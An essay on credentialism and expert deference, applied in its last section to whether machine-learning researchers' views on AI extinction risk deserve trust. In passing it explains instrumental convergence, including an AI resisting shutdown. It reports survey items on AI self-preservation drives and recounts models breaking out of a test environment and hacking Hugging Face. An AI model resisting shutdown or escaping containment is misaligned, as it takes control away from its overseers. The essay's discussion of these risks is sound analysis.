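# Credentialism and whom to trust on AI risk

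## What a degree certifies: Randall Collins and the sociological critique

Credentialism is the habit of giving credentials more weight than they deserve as evidence of competence. A credential here is any degree, title, licence or institutional post that other people take as a sign of competence. The critique of credentialism developed in the sociology of education and focused on employers who demanded diplomas for jobs that did not seem to need them. Some writers use the word more neutrally. In the LibreTexts textbook chapter *The Credentialized Society*, it means the common practice of relying on credentials when hiring people or assigning them status, whether or not the reliance is a mistake.

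People who cannot follow a technical dispute have to judge the people making the arguments instead. Credentials are the easiest thing to judge them by, because anyone can look them up in a minute and understand them without expertise. Most of the public is in this position on whether advanced AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future, and people on both sides of that dispute point to professors and prizewinners. Whether they should depends on what a degree or a post certifies, which social scientists have debated for half a century, mostly in relation to wages.

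### Why degrees pay

People with more schooling tend to earn more. According to human capital theory, which the economist Gary Becker set out in *Human Capital* (1964), this is because schools teach skills that make workers more productive, and employers pay more for productive workers. On this view, a degree is evidence of training.

Michael Spence, another economist, showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that the same wage gap could appear even if schools taught nothing. Signalling means showing a hidden quality by doing something that costs less for those who have it. Suppose able workers produce 2 and the rest produce 1, with or without a degree, and employers cannot tell them apart at an interview. A degree costs an able worker 0.6 in money, time and effort, and costs the others 1.2 because they find the work harder. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to anyone without.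 After the cost of the degree, an able worker is left with 1.4, which is more than the 1 they would earn without it, while one of the others would be left with only 0.8. So all the able workers get degrees and the others don't, employers find that graduates do produce 2, and no one has a reason to change anything.

Getting degrees is also wasteful. If half the workers were able and degrees did not exist, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5. Even the able workers would be better off, since they end up with only 1.4 when they get degrees. They still get them because, once degrees exist, employers assume that a worker without a degree is worth only 1.

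The degree sorts workers because it costs the able less than the less able. Graduates earn 2 and non-graduates earn 1, so the degree separates the two groups as long as it costs the able less than 1 and the less able more than 1. If easier courses, say, cut the cost for the less able from 1.2 to 0.9, they also gain by getting a degree at the old wages. Everyone then gets one, and it stops sorting. Employers who notice will stop paying graduates 2. They may lower the graduate wage until most of the less able stop getting degrees. If half of all workers are able, that wage settles at 1.9, and nine graduates in ten are able. Or employers may start asking for a longer degree that is still too expensive for the less able.

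Randall Collins, an American sociologist, thought both stories overstated the role of productivity. He argued that people compete for well-paid, respected jobs, and that those who hold them want to keep them for their own kind. In *Functional and Conflict Theories of Educational Stratification*, Collins (1971) borrowed Max Weber's idea of a status group: people who share a culture, including manners, tastes and ways of talking, and who treat one another as equals. In his account, schools teach the culture of a status group. Employers from that group hire managers who share its culture, and for the lower ranks they hire people who learned at school to respect it. Collins made the case at book length in *The Credential Society* (1979).

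### What Collins found

The usual explanation for rising educational requirements for jobs was that technology had made work harder. Collins broke this explanation into claims he could check against evidence. If industrial economies were replacing simple jobs with complex ones, the changing mix of jobs should explain most of the rise in workers' schooling. Using figures from a 1964 study by Folger and Nam, he estimated that it explained 15 percent of the rise in the United States in the twentieth century. The other 85 percent occurred within the same job categories.

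Some of that 85 percent may reflect real demands, because a job can keep its title and still get harder. Collins's reply rested on Ivar Berg's analysis of government skill ratings, which suggested that workers' schooling had come to exceed what their jobs required, but those ratings covered only 1950 and 1960. Handel (2017), in *Changing educational profiles of detailed occupations, 1990-2001*, points out that researchers still lack repeated direct measures of the skills jobs require, and that the common workaround misses any change within occupations, which is what the 85 percent consists of. The figure is therefore best read as a ceiling on how much of the rise was inflation.

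Employers' stated requirements went up. In a national survey of 1937–38, 1 percent of employers wanted a high school diploma for unskilled work, compared with 17 percent in a 1967 survey of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between the two surveys, the share wanting at least a college degree for managers rose from 12 to 44 percent. The comparison is rough because the later survey covered a single region and only establishments with 100 or more employees.

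Collins found that most skilled manual workers had learned their trade on the job or casually, and that firms mostly retrained people informally when the technology changed. Even in engineering, about 40 percent of practitioners in the early 1950s had no college degree. *Bridging the Gaps between Engineering Education and Practice*, a later paper by Brunhaver, Korte and colleagues, similarly reports that working engineers say they learned most of what they do on the job. It also reports that degree programmes often follow an outdated image of the profession.

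Collins also tried to test his theory against the technological one, using the 309 organisations in the 1967 survey. Requirements for white-collar staff were highest where employers put most weight on loyalty and a clean police record. He took this emphasis as a sign that they wanted well-socialised employees. Technological change also raised requirements, but only in smaller, local organisations and in sectors with less emphasis on such control. He judged the status effects to be stronger. In an interview decades later, Collins (2018), in *Educational Credential Inflation*, recalled that high-tech organisations had demanded less education than low-tech ones. His 1971 account was more mixed and gave the technological theory some support.

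### Closing the professions

Medicine and law are hard cases for Collins, because few patients would want a self-taught surgeon. In 1971 he accepted that training for these professions was plausibly relevant and "possibly essential". But he objected that nobody could check, because once the law requires a degree, there are no practitioners without degrees to compare with those who have them.

The degree requirement is fairly recent. Collins often points out that Abraham Lincoln learned law as an apprentice and never went to law school. In 1870 no American government licensed physicians, but by 1900 almost every state and territory did. Sandvick (2014), in *Licensing American Physicians*, traces the first push to "Regular" physicians who wanted to marginalise their Homeopathic and Eclectic competitors. The elite Regulars later joined educated Homeopaths and Eclectics in lobbying for the laws.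 In law, the Society of American Law Teachers (SALT), in *More History of the Regulation of Legal Education*, cites the historian Jerold Auerbach's view that the law schools' association set out to put profitable rival schools out of business and to keep Jews, African Americans and immigrants out of the profession. In 1909 the American Bar Association restricted admission to citizens. By Collins's account, engineering was the last major profession to adopt credentials, and employers never tried to restrict entry to it as doctors and lawyers did with their professions.

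Collins went further and called medical school requirements "essentially arbitrary screening devices". He argued that virtually nobody fails out, that grades bear no relation to later performance, and that doctors really learn their work as interns and residents. He proposed that every medical career begin with a job as a hospital orderly, followed by about two years of school and then an apprenticeship. The evidence does not fully support his case. Few students fail partly because medical schools reject most weak applicants, and among people who have all met the same high admission standard, small differences in grades may predict little even if the standard is sensible.

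Collins proposed "credential abolitionism" for the economy as a whole. He wanted to end compulsory schooling and make it illegal for employers to require formal credentials, though he did not expect this to happen soon.

### Credential inflation

Credential inflation is a rise in the qualifications demanded for a job without a matching rise in the skill it needs. Collins thought the growing supply of higher education drove it. The United States had nine colleges at the Revolution, 811 colleges and universities by 1880 and 2,337 by 1966. In *Educational Entrepreneurship in a Changing America*, his foreword to the 2019 edition of Collins's book, Stevens writes that founders wanted to save souls and train workers, and also to raise the price of land. As diplomas became common, they lost their distinction, so employers who wanted distinguished staff asked for more schooling, and families bought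 it. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Failing Grades*, Collins compared this to wanting every school's football team to win 90 percent of its games.

In a 2011 article, *Credential Inflation and the Future of Universities*, Collins again argued that employers demand more education because the supply of graduates has grown. In the 2018 interview he compared this process with monetary inflation, but said that printing money costs almost nothing, while each new round of degrees requires buildings, salaries and years of students' lives. Credential inflation therefore runs into periodic crises when families or governments can no longer pay. His examples of credential inflation were American police officers, who now need a college degree for a job that once required less education, and business managers, for whom an MBA has replaced the bachelor's degree.

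Cross-national evidence broadly supports Collins. *How did occupational returns to education change over time* (2024) finds that the occupational advantage from education declines over time, as one would expect if schooling grew faster than the number of high-status jobs. Evidence on pay fits his account less well. If degrees lose value as more people earn them, the wage advantage of college graduates should not rise with their numbers, yet in the United States it grew sharply after 1980 while their numbers were still rising. In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz attribute this growth to demand for skills outpacing the supply of graduates.

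### How much do schools teach?

Bryan Caplan, an economist, arrives near Collins's conclusions by Spence's route. In *The Case Against Education* (2018) he guesses that signalling accounts for about 80 percent of the payoff to schooling, with degrees serving to show intelligence, diligence and a willingness to conform. Much of his case rests on the final year. If employers paid for learning, each year of college should add roughly as much to earnings as the last, but the year in which students graduate adds far more than the years before it. (People who quit just short of a degree may differ from those who finish, so the jump does not measure signalling alone.)

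The best evidence for human capital comes from cases where something other than talent decided who got more schooling. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), pooled studies of more than 600,000 people, including studies of changes in the school-leaving age, and found that an extra year of education raised IQ scores by between one and five points. Gaurab Aryal, Manudeep Bhuller and Fabian Lange (2022) used a Norwegian school reform to separate the effects of productivity and signaling on pay. They attributed roughly 70 percent of the return to higher productivity, close to the reverse of Caplan's split. Damon Clark and Paco Martorell, in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (2014), compared students who barely passed their exit exams with students who barely failed. The two groups had nearly the same skills, and their later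 earnings hardly differed even though only one group had the diploma.

These results make it hard to believe that schools teach nothing useful. They are weaker evidence on whether a master's degree makes a better police chief, because compulsory schooling laws and high school exams affect teenagers, and Collins's sharpest complaints are about later education. In 2018 Collins was still saying that economists had never tested the signalling theory, although they had been testing it for decades.

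Many large American firms have recently announced that they no longer require degrees for certain jobs, which is a small test of Collins's proposal to ban such requirements by law. The Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School studied these firms' subsequent hiring in *Skills-Based Hiring* (2024), and estimated that the change had opened a job to a worker without a degree in fewer than one in 700 hires. Managers mostly kept choosing graduates. They may have been right about who could do the work, or they may just have preferred people like themselves. Either way, removing the requirement from job advertisements did little, which suggests that a legal ban might also do little.

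### Creating a skill and predicting it

Most of this quarrel is about whether schooling creates skill, but a stranger deciding whom to believe needs to know whether people with the degree are more likely to have the skill than people without it. In Spence's example, the degree creates no skill but predicts it perfectly. So even if schools do not teach people to do the job, a degree may help identify who can do it. A successful attack on gatekeeping would still leave open how well the degree predicts its holder's skill.

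Some of Collins's evidence bears on prediction. Summarising Berg, he wrote that better-educated employees were not generally more productive than their colleagues, and were sometimes less so, in groups that included bank tellers, engineers and industrial research scientists. This doesn't show that a degree is useless to an outsider, because the comparisons covered only people whom employers had already chosen for the same work. A firm that hires an engineer without a degree has usually seen some other strength in him, so the graduates were being compared with the strongest non-graduates. An outsider comparing a random graduate with a random non-graduate faces a wider gap. Collins also reported that, among engineers, good grades and higher degrees generally did predict technical responsibility, though not necessarily salary.

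Gatekeeping can make a credential more informative. If Collins is right that doctors learn medicine as residents, then someone without a medical degree has almost certainly missed the training that matters, because hospitals take only medical graduates as residents. The degree is then an excellent guide to who can treat pneumonia, even if the lectures taught little. Where entry is open, as it was for the engineers of the 1950s, the lack of a degree is much weaker evidence that someone can't do the job. It may be weakest in a new field. Collins observes that the founders of the personal computer industry dropped out because their technology was too new for any university to teach. The one exception to his general complaint is academic research, where students work as apprentices to researchers and so learn the job while earning the credential.

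## When a credential is good evidence: the rationalist suspicion and its critics

A listener who can follow an argument has more to go on than the speaker's degree. The rationalist community, a movement that grew up around a few blogs in the late 2000s, has long debated how much the degree still matters in that case. Its members think of rationality as "a set of skills you could train in", as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander puts it in *The Craft And The Codex* (2018). Many are wary of credentials and often cite an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the community's founders and a self-taught AI researcher with no degree.

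### Argument and authority

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. A listener should believe the geologist more. But if each then presents a full technical case, the two cases are equally good, and the listener understands both and checks the references, Yudkowsky thinks the geologist has at most a minor advantage.

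He explains this with a chain of causes. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who meet those arguments tend to believe the claim. An expert's belief is therefore evidence of good arguments, and good arguments are evidence of truth. Someone who already knows how good the arguments are learns little more from finding out who believes them. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for part of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery. Hearing that it is night makes a slippery sidewalk more likely, but only because the sprinkler may be on. For someone who can see the sprinkler running, the time of day adds nothing. In such cases one piece of evidence *screens off* another: once you know the first, the second is uninformative. In symbols,

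P(truth | argument, expert belief) = P(truth | argument).

Yudkowsky limits this to listeners who can follow the argument, since to anyone else the technical details are "just impressive noises". Even capable listeners can't ignore authority completely, because a better authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that nobody has mentioned, and some steps take decades of experience to judge. Yudkowsky grants that if he and the physicist E. T. Jaynes made the same statement about probability theory, Jaynes would deserve slightly more belief. He adds that, because "algebra trumps authority", he was once able to find an error in one of Jaynes's books.

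### When the check is imperfect

Most listeners can check an argument only in part, so a credential can still be useful evidence to them. Suppose 1,000 people speak up on a technical question and 100 of them are competent. Of the competent, 80 percent hold a relevant credential, compared with 5 percent of the rest. That makes 80 competent and 45 incompetent credential holders, so a speaker with the credential has a 64 percent chance of being competent. Only 20 of the 875 speakers without it, or 2.3 percent, are competent.

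Now the listener checks the arguments. Competent speakers pass 70 percent of the time and the others 5 percent, and within each group credential holders pass as often as everyone else. The chance that a speaker is competent becomes:

| | Before the check | Argument passes | Argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the credential | 64% | 96% | 36% |
| Without the credential | 2.3% | 25% | 0.7% |

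Outsiders who pass the check are about ten times as likely to be competent as outsiders in general, but three in four of them are still incompetent, because so many incompetent outsiders were checked. In this example, a credential holder whose argument fails is more likely to be competent than an outsider whose argument passes. For 96 percent of the outsiders who pass to be competent, the check would have to let through only about one incompetent speaker in 1,500, instead of one in 20. If it let none through, everyone who passed would be competent and the credential would add nothing, as in Yudkowsky's essay. Few people can check arguments that well outside their own field.

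The numbers also depend on how many competent people lack the credential. In a new field with no degree courses, perhaps only 20 percent of competent people would have it. An outsider who passed the check would then have a 57 percent chance of being competent. If training teaches people to sound convincing whether or not they are right, incompetent credential holders will pass more often than the example assumes, and passing will be weaker evidence that a credential holder is competent.

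### Fields with bad incentives

Screening off concerns a single speaker and a single argument. Yudkowsky also complains more broadly that a whole field can be wrong in ways an outsider can see. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) he argues that whether people should expect to do something unusually well depends largely on what the established experts gain by being right. An amateur can't expect to predict Microsoft's share price, because anyone who spots a mistake in it can make money by trading, and the trading corrects the mistake. By contrast, the people who run the European Central Bank don't get large bonuses when Europe's economy does better, as Yudkowsky points out in a companion piece, *Hero Licensing* (2017).

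The book's main example is the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky concluded from reading economics blogs that the bank's policy was costing Japan trillions of dollars, and he took faster growth under new leadership as confirmation. That growth is weak evidence, because Japan's economy had already grown in 2010 and 2012, before the leadership changed, and many other things affect growth. Yudkowsky had also sided with some professional economists against others, which is less impressive than being right when the whole profession is wrong.

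*Hero Licensing* is an imaginary conversation, set in 2010, about how people react to outsiders who try something ambitious. In it, Yudkowsky gives himself a 10 percent chance of writing an enormously successful work of Harry Potter fan fiction. A critic called Pat thinks 0.1 percent would be generous, and asks which awards Yudkowsky can name, which leading authors he has consulted and what he has written before. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license", by which he means asking for proof that he already has the status to attempt such a thing. A second critic, Maude, thinks fan fiction is easy but finds it absurd that he should expect to contribute to AI safety. She argues that academics would already be working on the problem if it mattered. Yudkowsky replies that grant-makers lose nothing by neglecting an important problem, so their neglect is poor evidence that it is unimportant.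 He thinks each critic is defending only the pecking order they care about.

Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue knowing that the story had become hugely popular, and people whose equally bold predictions fail seldom write dialogues about them. Pat's questions were also about more than status, since past work and knowledge of a field help to predict success. Bad incentives are a reason to trust a field's credentials less, but they don't make a particular outsider right. Yudkowsky knows that his argument is easy to misuse. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, he warns that a sloppy thinker will always find a way to dismiss the experts, even physicists on the Higgs boson, as part of a broken academic system.

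### Convincing falsehoods

Alexander, who is sympathetic to much of this, gave one of the best replies to it in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were just as persuasive but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

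He points out that this is the right thing to do under probability theory. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true. In the worked example, incompetent speakers would then pass the check as often as competent ones. The figures would stay at 64 and 2.3 percent, and the credential would be the listener's only evidence.

Alexander doesn't recommend this attitude for everything. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and gives up on it mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also thinks society needs some people who follow arguments to strange conclusions, since nobody else will notice when a basic belief is wrong. But he thinks that for the average person, refusing to be argued into weird beliefs is a sensible defence against salesmen and politicians.

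Deference means adopting a view because of who holds it, without judging the reasons oneself. Alexander's case for it seems right wherever a person cannot find out how often they get fooled. Someone who has tested their judgement in a field and done well has less reason to defer.

### Experts outside their field

Deferring to a credential makes sense only if it covers the question. Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and the Nobel Peace Prize, and later announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. Medical researchers tested the idea and found that it didn't work. Pauling is the leading example in Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). Ballantyne defines trespassers as people with expertise in one field who pass judgement in another where they lack it. He thinks expertise requires enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions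 and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A chemist may have neither in cancer medicine. A Nobel Prize may still show that the chemist is clever, but clever people can be wrong about cancer.

Trespassing is harder to avoid when a question spans several fields. Ballantyne gives the example of what killed the dinosaurs, a question that draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Hardly anyone is an expert in all four, so almost everyone who answers with confidence is trespassing in at least one. He concludes that researchers should be much less sure of their answers to such questions. A few learn what they need from the other field, like the philosopher Alfred Mele, who learned enough neuroscience to judge scientists' claims that free will is an illusion.

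The economics blogger Noah Smith objects to Ballantyne in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asking who gets to draw a field's boundaries. A field that polices its own boundaries can use the charge of trespassing to shut out critics, much as the medical profession once used licensing to shut out competitors. Neil Levy and R. Varley take a middle position in *Mind the guardrails*. They think outsiders often have enough relevant skill and evidence to justify an opinion, but only if they also know whom in the field to take seriously, and how seriously. This condition is hard to meet because people usually pick up that knowledge by working in the field.

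Experts can also help by saying where their expertise stops. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, discusses the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's guideline that experts should qualify what they say outside their field whenever listeners are likely to take it as expert testimony.

### Choosing between experts

Sometimes two people with good credentials in the right field disagree. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between them:

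- the arguments each of them gives;
- how many other experts agree with each;
- appraisals by people able to judge their expertise, including formal credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records, meaning how their past checkable claims turned out.

Laypeople can't judge most of the technical steps in an argument, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as a real but unreliable sign of expertise, since a well-coached witness can look just as good.

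He regards credentials as a form of agreement among experts. Examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the examiners think fundamental. This is as true of a diploma in astrology as of any other, so a degree is only as good as the examiners.

Counting experts can also mislead. Suppose an expert believes a certain kind of claim 80 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false. Learning that this expert believes the claim multiplies the odds in its favour by four, which raises an even chance to 80 percent. If a second, equally accurate expert reached the same view independently, the odds multiply by four again, raising the chance to 94 percent. But if the second expert copied the first, the chance stays at 80 percent, no matter how many others copy them too.

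Goldman proves the general version. Once you know that X believes a claim, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is false).

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Y can add evidence without running separate experiments, by listening to X's reasons and trying hard to find a flaw, provided Y would probably have found one if it existed. Goldman thinks scientists often meet this condition because they criticise one another. He doubts that creationists do to the same degree, so he wouldn't side with them even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

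Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to detect.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. When some experts have proved themselves this way, it is reasonable to extend some trust to the students they train and the colleagues they vouch for. This is perhaps the strongest argument for credentials, but it applies only where somebody has checked the record. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession had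 plenty of credentials but little evidence of real expertise.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that Goldman's tests don't help people when they most need them. To judge whether experts are independent enough, or whether their past successes are relevant, a layperson would already need expertise. Scientists constantly have to rely on one another, for instance, and it takes an insider to tell when they do so too much. Lasting disputes also tend to have people with impressive credentials on both sides. Frederick Seitz, for example, was a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who sided with the climate sceptics. Levy's explanation is that when the tests give a clear answer, people apply them and the dispute soon ends, which leaves only the disputes the tests can't settle.

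That is a good reason not to expect much from credentials in a long-running public controversy. It is a weaker objection to using them in everyday cases, such as choosing a doctor over a quack, where Levy accepts that people use the tests sensibly. He also accepts that a near consensus among experts is, other things being equal, a strong reason to believe them.

### When experience makes experts reliable

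Whether a field can build up a good track record depends partly on its subject. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skills of firefighters and nurses, spent several years trying to work out when to trust professionals' intuition. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they concluded that intuition becomes reliable when the environment is regular enough to contain clues to what will happen next and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

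Nurses who care for sick infants meet both conditions, because infections have early signs and the nurse soon learns which babies were ill. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts meet neither. Experience still makes them more confident, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. The same person can also be reliable at one task but not another. A financial analyst may judge a company's prospects well and still be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

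Their conclusion is about intuition, so it doesn't rule out good forecasts based on calculation or explicit argument. Astronomers can predict eclipses a century away because they have a well-tested theory. In a field with neither good feedback nor such a theory, a doctorate is still good evidence that someone knows the research and the main arguments. Goldman counts that as expertise in a weak sense, and a person can have it while being wrong about the field's central questions.

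## The argument that real machine-learning researchers are not worried

Sceptics about AI risk have often appealed to the credentials of people who work in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Their argument has three premises:

1. Machine-learning researchers are the experts on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Most machine-learning researchers are not worried.
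3. Everyone else should defer to the experts.

So everyone else should not worry either.

Journalists often argued this way around 2015, after Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk said publicly that advanced AI frightened them. A *Popular Science* article replied that "genuine A.I. researchers" had no such fears. The second premise is a factual claim that has to be tested with surveys. The other two premises are open to question whatever the survey results are.

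### A poll about dates

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, presented some data in an MIT Technology Review article titled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He was arguing against the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had done much to spread that worry.

Etzioni's evidence was a poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional association. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the association sent 193 fellows a single question that March about when "we will achieve" superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty fellows, or 41 percent, replied.

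| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years away | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat. But the poll didn't ask about threats. A fellow who chose "more than 25 years" might have expected superintelligence to be harmless or to kill everyone in 2050.

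One of those fellows was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known people worried about AI. He had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had in effect counted him as unconcerned. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Bostrom himself expected superintelligence later than most of the experts he had surveyed. They added that Etzioni's poll could have carried the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

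Bostrom's own survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers did ask about harm. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This bears much more directly on whether researchers are worried, though it combines existential catastrophe with milder outcomes such as lasting mass unemployment.

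They also used a story to argue against relying on eminent people. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about his own field, but it doesn't show how often, because people seldom retell dismissals that turned out to be right.

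In a brief response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said everyone agreed on the need for data. He did not defend the step from "not soon" to "not dangerous".

### A list of worried researchers

Scott Alexander had answered the same argument a year earlier in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), which listed ten living researchers, plus Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. To qualify, someone had to be a full professor with highly cited papers or a respected scientist in industry, and had to have made strong statements about superintelligence arriving soon or being extremely dangerous. The list included Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning.

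The list was enough to refute anyone who said that no real researcher worried. It couldn't show what most researchers thought, because Alexander had picked people for their opinions, which is what he accused the journalists of doing. Not everyone on the list was worried. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected machines to replace humanity and welcomed it.

When Alexander answered professors by citing other professors, he also accepted that professors' opinions were what mattered. He had a reason to, since by his account people first said they would listen when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" was concerned, and then, when Hawking and Gates spoke up, said they would listen to experts in the field. He was still arguing this way, half in jest, five years later in his review of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2020), where he listed Russell's credentials and called the book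 proof that top scientists took AI safety seriously.

Alexander didn't think the two sides were far apart. In 2015 Yann LeCun, who headed Facebook's AI lab and was probably the most vocal sceptic, said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for some thought and precautions. Alexander noted that the leading worriers wanted much the same. They wanted a few bright people working on the problem and no ban on research. The two sides agree less now. Some politicians propose banning superintelligence, and LeCun says he isn't worried about extinction at all.

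### Who is an expert on catastrophe?

People who build machine-learning systems know how those systems work and where they fail, and whether AI could end in catastrophe depends partly on those facts. It also depends on how systems far more capable than today's would behave, and on how well governments and companies would respond when something went wrong. Nearly everyone who tries to answer the question is therefore trespassing by Ballantyne's standard.

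Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, checked how well AI researchers knew the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 percent replied, giving him 111 respondents. He asked how familiar they were with various terms, including "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. An AI that wants to cure cancer and an AI that wants to win at chess will both fail if someone switches them off, so either might resist a shutdown even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Much of the case for worry relies on this idea, yet 63 percent of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract puts the share who had heard of it at 21 percent, but that is the share who knew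 it well or fairly well.)

People can know an idea without knowing its name. About half of Field's respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

The respondents who knew the least about AI safety were the least concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

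Concern may also lead people to study the subject, since someone who finds the idea silly has no reason to learn its vocabulary. People who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence that astrology is true.

Field's survey included a small experiment that randomly gave each respondent one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, one of them by Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. If ignorance was keeping researchers calm, the warnings should have alarmed them, but their opinions hardly changed. The test was weak, though, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people finished it, about 22 per passage.

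The link between knowledge and concern was also weak. Familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. Safety researchers made up 9.3 percent of the sample, at most ten people, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Their agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If the safety researchers also knew the term well, as seems likely, they could account for most of the correlation even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among everyone else.

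So the survey provides little evidence about why researchers are calm, but it is more useful for assessing the first premise. If most machine-learning researchers haven't studied a central argument for the risk, their calm isn't an expert judgment of that argument. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than their colleagues about some technical parts of machine learning.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, had made a similar complaint from experience in *Facing ai extinction* (2023). He wrote that he used to assume his colleagues had good reasons not to worry, but after ten years in the field he decided that the reasons were mainly cultural and historical. In his view, several rounds of hype and disappointment had led researchers to stop asking what would happen if they succeeded, and to dismiss outsiders who asked as ignorant. This is his personal impression, and he is firmly on one side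 of the dispute.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the first premise from the other side. In *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he argued that national security specialists also have relevant expertise, since they regularly deal with serious dangers and study how destructive acts spread through a society. He hadn't seen many of them resign to warn the world about AI. But their silence is evidence only if they had looked into the risk, and in the spring of 2023 few of them had much reason to have done so.

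Cowen's other point is harder to answer. He thinks people's views on AI rest mostly on their priors, or what they already believed about the world. He believes that decentralised societies are fairly robust and that intelligence is far from the dominant factor in human affairs, while many worriers think societies are fragile and intelligence is decisive. Cowen asks who the experts are on which set of priors is more realistic, and a doctorate in computer science or economics doesn't settle that question.

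Specialists from another field, computer security, commented after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Peter Hall quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits, who sees such cases as security incidents that better practices could help prevent. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less comfortable, because thousands of AI agents working together may eventually find a way through. Both know a lot about keeping intruders out of computers, which is relevant to containing today's models. Dinaburg declined to predict the future and said that alignment, the problem of getting an AI's behaviour and aims to match what people want, looked much harder than his own work.

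### What deference would show

Even if the first two premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a minority of experts can be worried enough to matter. If nine experts in ten put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the tenth puts it at 20 percent, most are not worried, but the average estimate is about 2 percent, which would give someone who deferred to the whole group a good deal to worry about.

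Whether to worry also depends on how much risk is acceptable. Researchers may know better than others how likely a disaster is, but they have no special authority on what level of risk to accept. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI lab, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, but hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

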